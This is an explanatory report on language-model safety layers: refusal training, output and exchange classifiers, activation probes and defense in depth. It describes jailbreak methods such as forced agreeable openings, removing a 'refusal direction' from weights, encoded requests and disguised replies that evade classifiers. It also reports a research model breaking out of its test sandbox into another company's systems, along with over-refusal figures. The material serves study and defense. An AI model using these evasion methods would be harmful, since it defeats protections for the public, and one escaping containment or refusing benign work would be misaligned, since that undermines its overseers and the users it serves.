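# Output classifiers and trained dispositions as separate layers of language model safety

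## What are the two layers, and how does a request pass through them?

Companies that offer large language models to the public protect them against misuse in two main ways. They train the model to decline harmful requests, and they add safety classifiers, which are separate models or programs that check text against a policy and can block it. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon may be refused by the model or blocked by a classifier, and often cannot tell which.

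A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. After this training, the model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller, more selective body of material, which changes the weights to make some replies more likely and others less likely. A trained disposition is a tendency that fine-tuning has built into the weights, such as refusing to help with weapons.

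### Refusals and blocks

A model generates a refusal such as "I can't help with that" token by token, like any other response. Fine-tuning makes refusals very likely in reply to certain requests but doesn't guarantee them. A block happens outside the model. A classifier gives the text a score or a label, and if the result meets a criterion the developer has set, the surrounding software withholds the text, regardless of what the model wrote or was about to write.

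Because the two layers are separate, a developer can change one and leave the other alone. Anthropic does this with a model that it offers under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use the version called Fable, which has strict safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. The version called Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations have to apply for access.

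Sources use different names for the two layers. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes model-level from system-level mitigations. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an independent survey from August 2026, uses "deployment-level" for the second group. It also includes more safeguards at each level, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data and controlling who gets access.

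### Two requests, step by step

A chatbot might receive two messages about mustard gas. One asks how to make it. The other comes from an emergency physician who asks how it damages the lungs and how soon symptoms appear. A filter that looked only for the name of the gas would block both. The following paragraphs describe a typical pipeline, which consists of the guarded model (the language model that the classifiers protect) and all its classifiers. Companies differ in which checks they run and in what order.

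An input classifier first checks the user's message against a policy. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the policy is a list of principles that define allowed and disallowed content, permitting recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. If the classifier works, it stops the first request here and lets the physician's through. The first user sees an error notice or, on some products, an answer from a weaker model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that requests that trip the safeguard on Claude Fable 5 go to Opus 5, an older and less capable model. At launch, Anthropic rerouted almost all biology questions this way, including everyday ones. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules and cut these fallbacks by about 85%, but it kept its restrictions on dual-use work in fields such as toxicology, so a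 question like the physician's may still come close to triggering the safeguard.

OpenAI arranges the early check differently for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, describes a fast first classifier that checks only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. Both mustard gas messages would presumably count as on topic, so both conversations would go to a second, slower monitor, a language model that OpenAI has trained to place replies in a taxonomy of threats and block the high-risk ones. Neither user notices anything at this stage.

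The guarded model then answers or refuses, based on the conversation and any instructions from the company that runs the product. It should refuse the first request, perhaps offering safer information, and answer the physician. Either way, the user sees an ordinary reply. OpenAI also switches on a more cautious refusal boundary for accounts it has assessed as higher risk, so the same words can get an answer on one account and a refusal on another.

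The trained disposition sometimes produces unsafe replies and sometimes refuses harmless requests. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's replies without counting what the company's monitors would catch. The model responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On harmless biology prompts, it avoided needless refusals 97.8% of the time, slightly worse than its predecessor's 98.9%.

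Suppose the first user's disguised request gets past the input check and the model's disposition, and the model starts to write the instructions. An output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it. An exchange classifier checks the reply together with the conversation before it, which helps when the reply would look harmless by itself. Chatbots usually show text as the model produces it, so a check that runs during generation has to keep pace, or the user will see the harmful part before the check can stop it.

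Some of these checks read the network's activations instead of its text. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce each token, and an activation probe is a small classifier that checks them for telltale patterns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls these probes "activation classifiers" and defines them as "detectors that inspect a model's internal activity". For its higher-risk uses, GPT-6 Astra has probes that check for signs that the model is about to produce harmful content. OpenAI says that when they fire, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the reply or lets the stream resume. The physician might see the answer pause for a moment and then continue, while the first user would see it pause and then end.

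Probes don't fit neatly into either layer. Like other classifiers, a probe acts by blocking, and a developer can switch it off without changing the model's weights. But its input is the guarded model's own activations. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune new probes for each one. A probe is therefore less separate from the model than a classifier that sees only text, which raises the question of whether the probe and the model are more likely to fail together.

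If no check has fired by the end of the reply, the text stays in place. If an account keeps triggering OpenAI's monitors, the company may later pass it to deeper automated review, and in some cases to human reviewers, who can restrict or ban it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

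### Counting the errors

A layer can fail by missing something it should have stopped or by stopping something legitimate. The second kind of failure is a false refusal, whether it comes from the model or a classifier. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a system to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or attempts that yield a harmful answer.

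In a hypothetical test, testers send 200 harmful requests to a pipeline. The model refuses 180 and answers 20. The classifiers block 15 of those answers, so 5 reach the testers. The attack success rate is 10% for the model alone (20 in 200) and 2.5% for the pipeline (5 in 200). The testers also send 1,000 legitimate requests. The model refuses 10 and the classifiers block another 15, for a false refusal rate of 2.5%. When any layer can stop a request by itself, adding a layer can only reduce successful attacks and increase false refusals.

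Anthropic tested 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 86% succeeded without classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them. If the model behaved the same way in both runs, the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attempts that got past the model. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with classifiers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

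Published rates do not all measure the same thing, partly because testers switch on different amounts of the pipeline. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures describe the model layer. For the safeguarded configuration, the OpenAI system card gives results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. That configuration refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. SecureBio's test counts blocks and refusals together. The remaining 17.1% may not all be successful attacks, since SecureBio had noted that the previous model's unrefused answers varied a good deal in how dangerous they were.

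Some tests also score each attempt separately, while others, including one that OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra, give the attacker a budget of attempts and count the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. The two methods can produce very different results. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

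In this report, "false refusal" covers any block of a benign request, deliberate or not, because the difference won't matter much to a biologist whose harmless question is blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses "false positives" more narrowly, for uses that a classifier blocks but is not intended to block. It adds that Fable's classifiers will continue to block some benign uses deliberately, as a safety margin.

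### Defense in depth

Developers call this arrangement defense in depth, a term from military and security planning for protection that does not rely on any single barrier. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) argues for it on the grounds that offensive and defensive security work use much the same knowledge, so no one kind of safeguard can separate them. By September 2026, OpenAI listed its layers as "post-trained model refusals, system level safety classifiers", along with detection and disruption of threats after the fact.

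The fullest recent statement of layered protection is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, after one of the company's research models broke out of an isolated test environment in July and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Under its first heading, "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle", it covers four protections: alignment (training the model to behave as its developers intend), sandboxing (limits on what the model can reach), safeguards that block, and monitoring. If one fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm in time for someone to step in, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once a model is public, it relies more on alignment, classifiers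 and later investigation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the July break-out had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

These are companies' accounts of their own products. They show that both layers are in use but give much less evidence of how well the combination works. That depends on the assumption that one layer may catch what another misses. The International AI Safety Report illustrates this with stacked slices of Swiss cheese, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. The Swiss cheese model comes from the psychologist James Reason's work on human error and accidents in complex systems, and patient-safety researchers later adopted it.

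Sometimes the assumption plainly holds. In late 2026 OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, with different safeguards on. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) found that an early version without the biological classifiers rarely refused requests from a test about evading biological screening, although earlier models tested in the same way had refused them. Every version with the full production safeguards refused the task, so the rest of the pipeline made up for the failure of the trained disposition. Testers who had seen only the production versions would have missed that failure. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even with the classifiers off.

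One benchmark cannot show how often this happens, and OpenAI does not assume that it will. It trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", which means making the layers less likely to miss the same requests. In the invented count, the classifiers caught 15 of the 20 harmful answers that the model let through. If the classifiers had missed the same requests as the model, all 20 answers would have reached the testers, and the attack success rate would have been 10%, the same as without classifiers.

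## How is a model trained to refuse, and when does that training fail?

Before fine-tuning, a language model has little tendency to refuse anything. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the base and chat versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, on 330 harmful instructions. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, gave harmful answers 68.6% and 85.4% of the time. The fine-tuned chat versions did so 0% and 2.1% of the time. Developers can produce this change in several ways, which differ mainly in what the training rewards.

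### What each method rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with good replies, and the good reply to a harmful prompt is a refusal. Training adjusts the weights so that each token of the example reply becomes more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This training signal contains no information about why a refusal was the right reply, so the model can only learn whatever pattern the examples share.

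In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies instead of learning from fixed examples, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which ones people will prefer. Those predictions serve as the scores. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model judges the replies. Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, has that model use written principles, which saves a good deal of human labeling. Developers typically do supervised training before reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025).

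With both kinds of feedback, the developer uses its written policy only to produce labels, and the model has to infer the policy from many labeled cases. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) aims to fix this by including the text of the policy in training. The method applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply.

OpenAI starts with a helpful-only model, which has been trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. To create training examples, OpenAI gives a model each prompt with the relevant part of the policy, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by a reply. A reward model with access to the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the helpful-only model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about how to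 apply it without seeing it. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to grade compliance with the policy.

In OpenAI's published example, a user asks, in a simple cipher, for an untraceable way to take payments. The o1 model decodes the request in its chain of thought, identifies the cipher as an attempt to get around the policy, and refuses. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024 while refusing fewer harmless prompts. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because o1 differed from those models in many other ways.

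A model can learn to reason about a policy and still choose only between answering a request in full and refusing it. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both ask for the same technical details, but the first reads like an engineering exercise and the second is slightly blunter. OpenAI's o3, which had been trained with deliberative alignment, answered the first in full and refused the second outright, although an answer to either would have contained much the same dangerous information.

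Safe-completion training therefore grades the reply. One grader scores its safety from 0 (a severe violation of the policy) to 1 (full compliance), another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose someone asks a question whose answer has both legitimate and dangerous uses. With invented scores, a complete and dangerous answer might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that omits the operational details might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The helpfulness grader also gives credit for a well-explained refusal or a useful alternative, so the model can raise its reward even when it can't safely provide what the user wanted.

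Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, identical except for the safety training. They graded both versions' replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, about as safe on the others, and more helpful on all of them, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. In a separate evaluation, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%.

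The effect on severity may matter more for a layered system. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Unlike o3, GPT-5 had safe-completion training, but it was also a newer and more capable model, so the difference can't all be attributed to the training method.

Developers combine these methods. OpenAI confirms in its GPT-5 system card that the released models had safe-completion training. This training builds on deliberative alignment, which has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. OpenAI may have changed its recipe since GPT-5's release in August 2025. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic described a similar preference, for replies that are both compliant and helpful, in its training of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Research has continued in the same direction. *ALTSTEER*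 (2026) describes a growing body of work on replies that include explanations and safer alternatives, and its own method aims to add these without changing which requests a model refuses.

### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues found that, in the models they studied, safety training mostly changed the very beginning of the reply. Llama-2's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions. The researchers then took the base models, which had no safety training, and forced their replies to begin with a refusal phrase. When the phrase was "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The phrase made the base models look almost as safe as models with safety training, because text that opens with an apology and a "cannot" rarely goes on to give instructions.

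They also ran the base and chat models on ready-made harmful answers and measured, at each position, how far the two models' next-token probabilities diverged. The gap was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Fine-tuning had made the chat model very unlikely to start a harmful answer but had done little to stop it from continuing one. Llama-2's chat model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40.

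Training can make a model very unlikely to write a particular harmful answer by lowering only the probability of the answer's first token. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero, even if the second factor is still 1.

Qi and colleagues argue that both standard methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, tend to change only the opening of a reply. People who write supervised examples don't write replies that begin with dangerous instructions and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning grades the model's own replies, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, the model almost never produces a half-finished harmful answer to penalize.

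So the researchers wrote those unnatural examples themselves. Each contained a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2's chat model on 256 of them, mixed with ordinary material to keep the model useful. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The training helped less against an attack that automatically searches for wording that gets the model to comply. That attack's success rate on the same instructions fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

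*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reached a similar result by training in stages. Across three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training did. Well past the opening, between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 under standard training. Common training methods seem to produce shallow refusal, and developers seem able to train much of it away. Qi and colleagues' percentages come from small, old models, so they are a poor guide to how shallow refusals are in today's commercial systems.

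### A direction for refusal

Another group of researchers looked for refusal in the activations. One can treat a token's activations at each stage of processing as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters (weights). They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction in the space:

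refusal direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

This produced one candidate for each layer and each of several token positions. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusals on a separate set of instructions while changing little else.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the part of the activations along the refusal direction, refusals dropped sharply and the models gave unsafe answers. When they added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. Asked for three benefits of yoga, one model refused on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

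Permanently editing the weights has the same effect as removing the direction while the model runs. Results varied a good deal between models. After the edit, one Qwen model complied with 79.2% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark, but a similarly sized Llama-2 model running with its default instructions complied with only 22.6%. Without those instructions, the Llama-2 model complied with 79.9%. The edit requires access to the weights, so it is more of a problem for open models than for models that a company runs on its own servers.

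Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Harmful requests are both harmful and refused, so the difference in averages between them and harmless requests mixes the two properties. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two relevant papers from 2025. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction and found that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the network still represents the request as harmful. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal.

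*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, too vague, or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction in the model's activations, and the safety-related directions were closer together. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, alongside features specific to each kind that mostly affect how the refusal reads.

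Treating refusal as a single direction is still useful. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted a refusal direction from two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and confirmed that adding and removing it had the intended effects. The 2024 result is best read as showing that one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off in many models, though the network may not compute refusal along that direction alone.

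### When the reply has already begun

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examines why a model whose activations mark a request as harmful still complies when someone forces its reply to begin with a few agreeable words. The study covered four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a forced opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

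Kwon trained a probe to read harmfulness from the activations at the end of the prompt. Its average score was 0.975 for requests the model answered under attack, 0.966 for requests it refused without the attack, and 0.055 for harmless ones. The attack could not have changed these scores, because the network processes that part of the prompt before it reaches the forced opening. The experiment shows that the model complies despite a strong harm signal. With a weaker forced opening, which failed on some requests, the strength of the signal modestly predicted which requests the model would refuse.

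To find where refusal breaks, Kwon restored the harm signal at different points in the reply. Restoring it over the first half of a short window (the forced opening and the next 18 tokens) raised refusals to 42%, about as many as restoring it over the whole window. Restoring it over only the second half gave 6%, even at double strength, and restoring it at a single token at the start gave 9%. So the failure occurs early, as Qi and colleagues would predict, but spans several tokens.

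A stronger intervention copied in the whole difference between the model's internal states when refusing and when complying. It restored refusals to 74%, while a random change of the same size restored none. This suggests that the decision to refuse is spread over many dimensions and that the harm direction gives only partial control over it.

In the most informative experiment, Kwon cut the connections through which the early reply draws on the forced opening. In the chat model, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon cut equally strong connections elsewhere. Kwon then repeated the cut in the base model, which has had no safety training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while the control cut left it at 64%, so the base model depended on the opening in much the same way. Kwon concludes that the forced opening works mainly through a language model's ordinary tendency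 to continue what it has started, and that no special mechanism switches the refusal off. Safety training did leave the chat model with a weak tendency to refuse, which appeared once the connections were cut.

This is one author's work, and most of the causal experiments use a single very small model, with some repeated on a second chat model and a larger base model. The basic effect extends to somewhat larger models, with refusals falling from 98% to 24% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 100% to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a compatible result deeper into replies. When the researchers reinserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer, the activations at that marker clearly indicated harm, much more so than those at the answer's own tokens.

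In a pipeline, an attack that acts only on the reply cannot affect a check on the user's message. Kwon notes that input classifiers already have this advantage. The advantage disappears when the attacker changes the prompt, and Kwon's probe was sensitive even to ordinary differences in phrasing. The probe's average score for unsafe requests fell from 0.97 to 0.49 on a dataset with a different style from its training data.

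### The 2023 explanation and recent models

Before all of these experiments, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed the classic explanation of why refusals fail. *Jailbroken* attributes the failures to competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Objectives compete because developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. A prompt can make these objectives conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction the model has learned to follow. Generalization is mismatched because safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining does. The model can then interpret requests in forms that safety training never covered, and it answers them as it would ordinary requests.

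Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, and on more than 96% of all the prompts they evaluated. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate. Control experiments supported the reasoning. For example, when they reversed a set of instructions that discouraged refusal, GPT-4 no longer complied with any of the requests. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the explanation a "prominent hypothesis" and described the specific reasons for such failures as poorly understood.

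Later evidence supports the competing objectives explanation. Wei and colleagues suggested that once a reply has begun agreeably, a model's pretraining to continue text works against a sudden refusal, and Kwon's experiment on the base model is fairly direct evidence for that. Safe-completion training reduces the conflict by giving a clearly unsafe answer no reward for helpfulness, but this only works when the grader classifies the answer as unsafe.

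The mismatched generalization explanation needs more revision. Simple encodings got past GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, probably because their safety training had never included encoded requests. A year and a half later, o1 decoded such a request and applied the safety policy to the decoded text. A model that reasons about a policy can apply its general abilities to safety, which narrows the gap between those abilities and its safety training. This doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues' warning that making models larger would not be enough, because OpenAI had also changed the training.

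Refusal training still fails in recent models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that combining familiar jailbreak techniques got harmful answers from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment, in five of seven categories, while one technique alone had worked in only one. The test was small, so this is thin evidence. In OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused far more of the requests than its predecessor, but still not all of them.

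Newer research also distinguishes two kinds of failure that look the same in the model's output. Either the model's activations carry a clear signal that the request is harmful and the model complies anyway, or the attacker has altered the request so much that the signal is weak. An activation probe should detect the first kind better than the second. Even without a clever prompt, refusals can weaken from one version of a model to the next, as SecureBio found with an early GPT-6.2 Astra, and later fine-tuning can remove them.

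### Drafting an answer, then checking it

A disguised request may hide its purpose, but the answer usually reveals it. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method based on this observation, called "Answer-Then-Check". The model first summarizes the answer it would give in one to five sentences, then analyzes the summary against a safety policy, and finally either writes the full answer or refuses. The user sees only the full answer or the refusal.

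The researchers assembled about 80,000 harmful and harmless training examples, some of them written as jailbreaks. Most models refuse to write harmful drafts, so the researchers used a model without safety training to produce them. They fine-tuned two small open models on the examples and also trained a version with reinforcement learning, which rewarded safe drafts as well as safe final answers.

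On a benchmark of harmful requests, averaged over plain requests and seven kinds of jailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe responses 50.1% of the time before the training, 90.5% after supervised training and 99.3% after reinforcement learning. Filtering the original model's output with Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, gave 78.1%. Llama Guard also graded these results, filtered the training examples and supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning what Llama Guard rates as safe. But two other graders gave the reinforcement-learning version similarly high scores.

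False refusals also went down. On a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the supervised version answered 97.2% properly, up from 93.6%. The extra steps added some time, about a third for one of the two models on a set of mathematics problems. A variant that learned to skip the check on ordinary questions removed most of that delay.

The method depends on the model judging its own draft correctly. Cao and colleagues found that the supervised model wrote a harmful draft and then judged it safe on an average of 2.40% of prompts across four conditions, ranging from none with plain harmful requests to 7.99% under the most effective attack. These are shares of all prompts, including those where the draft was harmless, so the share of harmful drafts that passed the check must be higher. A different grader gave the drafts an average safety score of 0.79 out of 1. If that means that about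 a fifth of them were harmful, the check passed roughly one harmful draft in nine overall, and more than a third under the most effective attack. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different graders.

Reinforcement learning raised the average safety score of the drafts themselves to 0.995. The check then has few harmful drafts to catch, so most of the protection comes from what the model is disposed to write.

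Answer-then-check resembles an output classifier, but the same weights are used to write and check the draft, so one misunderstanding can affect both steps. Cao and colleagues found that the cases where the check had passed a harmful draft also got past other defenses, including a model that another team had trained with a different safety-reasoning method. They attribute this to the difficulty of the cases, some of which might look safe even to a human reader.

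## How do safety classifiers work, and what do they miss?

Most safety classifiers are language models trained to judge text rather than reply to it. A classifier has its own weights, so a prompt that gets the guarded model to comply may not change the classifier's verdict. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an unusually well-documented example. The company published a paper on them in January 2025 and another on a redesigned system in January 2026, though it withheld some details of the first system for security reasons.

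### From written rules to training examples

The written rules, or constitution, consist of two lists. In the chemical-weapons version that Anthropic published in 2025, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. The much longer harmless list includes school chemistry, cooking, batteries and common medicines, but also crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as creating a phishing scam or planning an assassination. These classifiers are not meant to block requests for help with those crimes, so the model itself has to refuse them.

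To turn the lists into training data, a helpful-only model writes queries that span the categories, then harmful and harmless replies to each query. Another model filters out accidental refusals. To make the examples more varied while keeping their meaning, language models then augment them by translating, paraphrasing, rewriting in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining these changes. The developers also add ordinary harmless material collected from contractors.

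Adding the harmless list improved robustness by more than 40% in Anthropic's tests. A classifier that hasn't learned to distinguish legitimate chemistry from harmful chemistry will give high scores to some harmless questions. To avoid blocking those, the developer has to let more harmful questions through.

Classifiers built from base models outperformed those built from models with safety training. The researchers suspect that safety training had already taught those models a different boundary between harmful and harmless content, for example that any discussion of explosives is harmful.

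### Scoring a reply token by token

The input classifier reads the whole message and classifies it once. Output classification is harder because the user is already reading the reply while it is being generated. At every token, Anthropic's output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the reply.

Each training example is a reply of T tokens with one label, y, which is 1 if the full reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The classifier has to predict that label from every possible opening of the reply, from the first token alone up to the whole text. Training minimizes this loss:

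loss = λ · L_NTP(t₁…t_T) + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_T′)), summed over T′ = 1, …, T

Here p(y = 1 | t₁…t_T′) is the estimated probability, after T′ tokens, that the reply is harmful. L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, penalizes wrong estimates. It equals −log p for a harmful reply and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. If the reply is harmful, the penalty is about 0.11 for an estimate of 0.9 and about 2.30 for an estimate of 0.1. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier from drifting too far from what it learned as a language model, and λ sets the weight of this term.

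In use, a single high score ends the reply, and later low scores can't undo that. The training therefore shifts gradually from the score at the current token to the highest score so far:

p = (1 − ω) · current score + ω · highest score so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the highest score from the start would match real use better, but it can make training unstable because the classifier would then learn from only one token in each reply.

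A classifier can recognize a harmful reply and still stop it too late. Anthropic checked this on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, and the full system blocked 96.7% of them. For attempts that only the output classifier had caught, the researchers cut the reply at the token where the score crossed the threshold and had a model grade the text the user would already have read. That text was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all 10,000 attempts. Faults in the surrounding software can also let text through. During outside testing of the prototype, one fault let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

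### What a threshold trades away

A classifier gives each conversation a score, and a developer chooses the threshold at which conversations are blocked. Suppose that a million conversations include 100 harmful ones. With a low threshold, a classifier might catch 95 of the 100 and block 10,000 harmless conversations. With a higher one, it might catch 80 and block 500. Changing the threshold doesn't make the classifier better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones. Because harmful conversations are so rare, most of the blocked conversations are harmless even at the higher threshold (500 of 580).

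Anthropic prioritized robustness in its 2025 prototype, which refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. For the successor, the researchers expanded the harmless list, trained on more data and chose the combination of input and output thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false refusals under a ceiling. On one collection of multi-turn conversations, for example, the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the false refusal rate.

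The successor raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Part of the improvement came from a narrower task, since the successor covered only chemical weapons, while the prototype also covered biological, radiological and nuclear ones. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

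An average over all traffic also hides how much more wrongful blocking affects some users than others. On 1,000 real user queries about chemistry, the guarded model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is written for people with graduate training. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't capable enough in chemistry.

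### When a reply looks harmless by itself

By 2026, Anthropic had found two general ways around separate input and output classifiers. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking message and had the model assemble them. Others got the model to disguise its reply, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". An output classifier that receives only the reply then evaluates a text about flavorings. The input classifier may have found nothing wrong with the message either, because the harm is clear only from the message and reply together.

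Disguises have a drawback for the attacker, because a model reasons less well in code. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

An exchange classifier addresses the problem by judging the reply together with the user's message. It checks the message first, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it. Anthropic used its existing input classifier for this, without any special training. In red-teaming, serious vulnerabilities per attempt fell by more than half. The old and new classifiers protected different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that this affected the comparison much. Compute use rose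 by 50%, because a larger classifier now processed every reply.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations are plainly harmless and don't need a check that takes a lot of compute. The next design, a cascade, runs a small classifier on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable, because an alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

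In Anthropic's cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is about

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units

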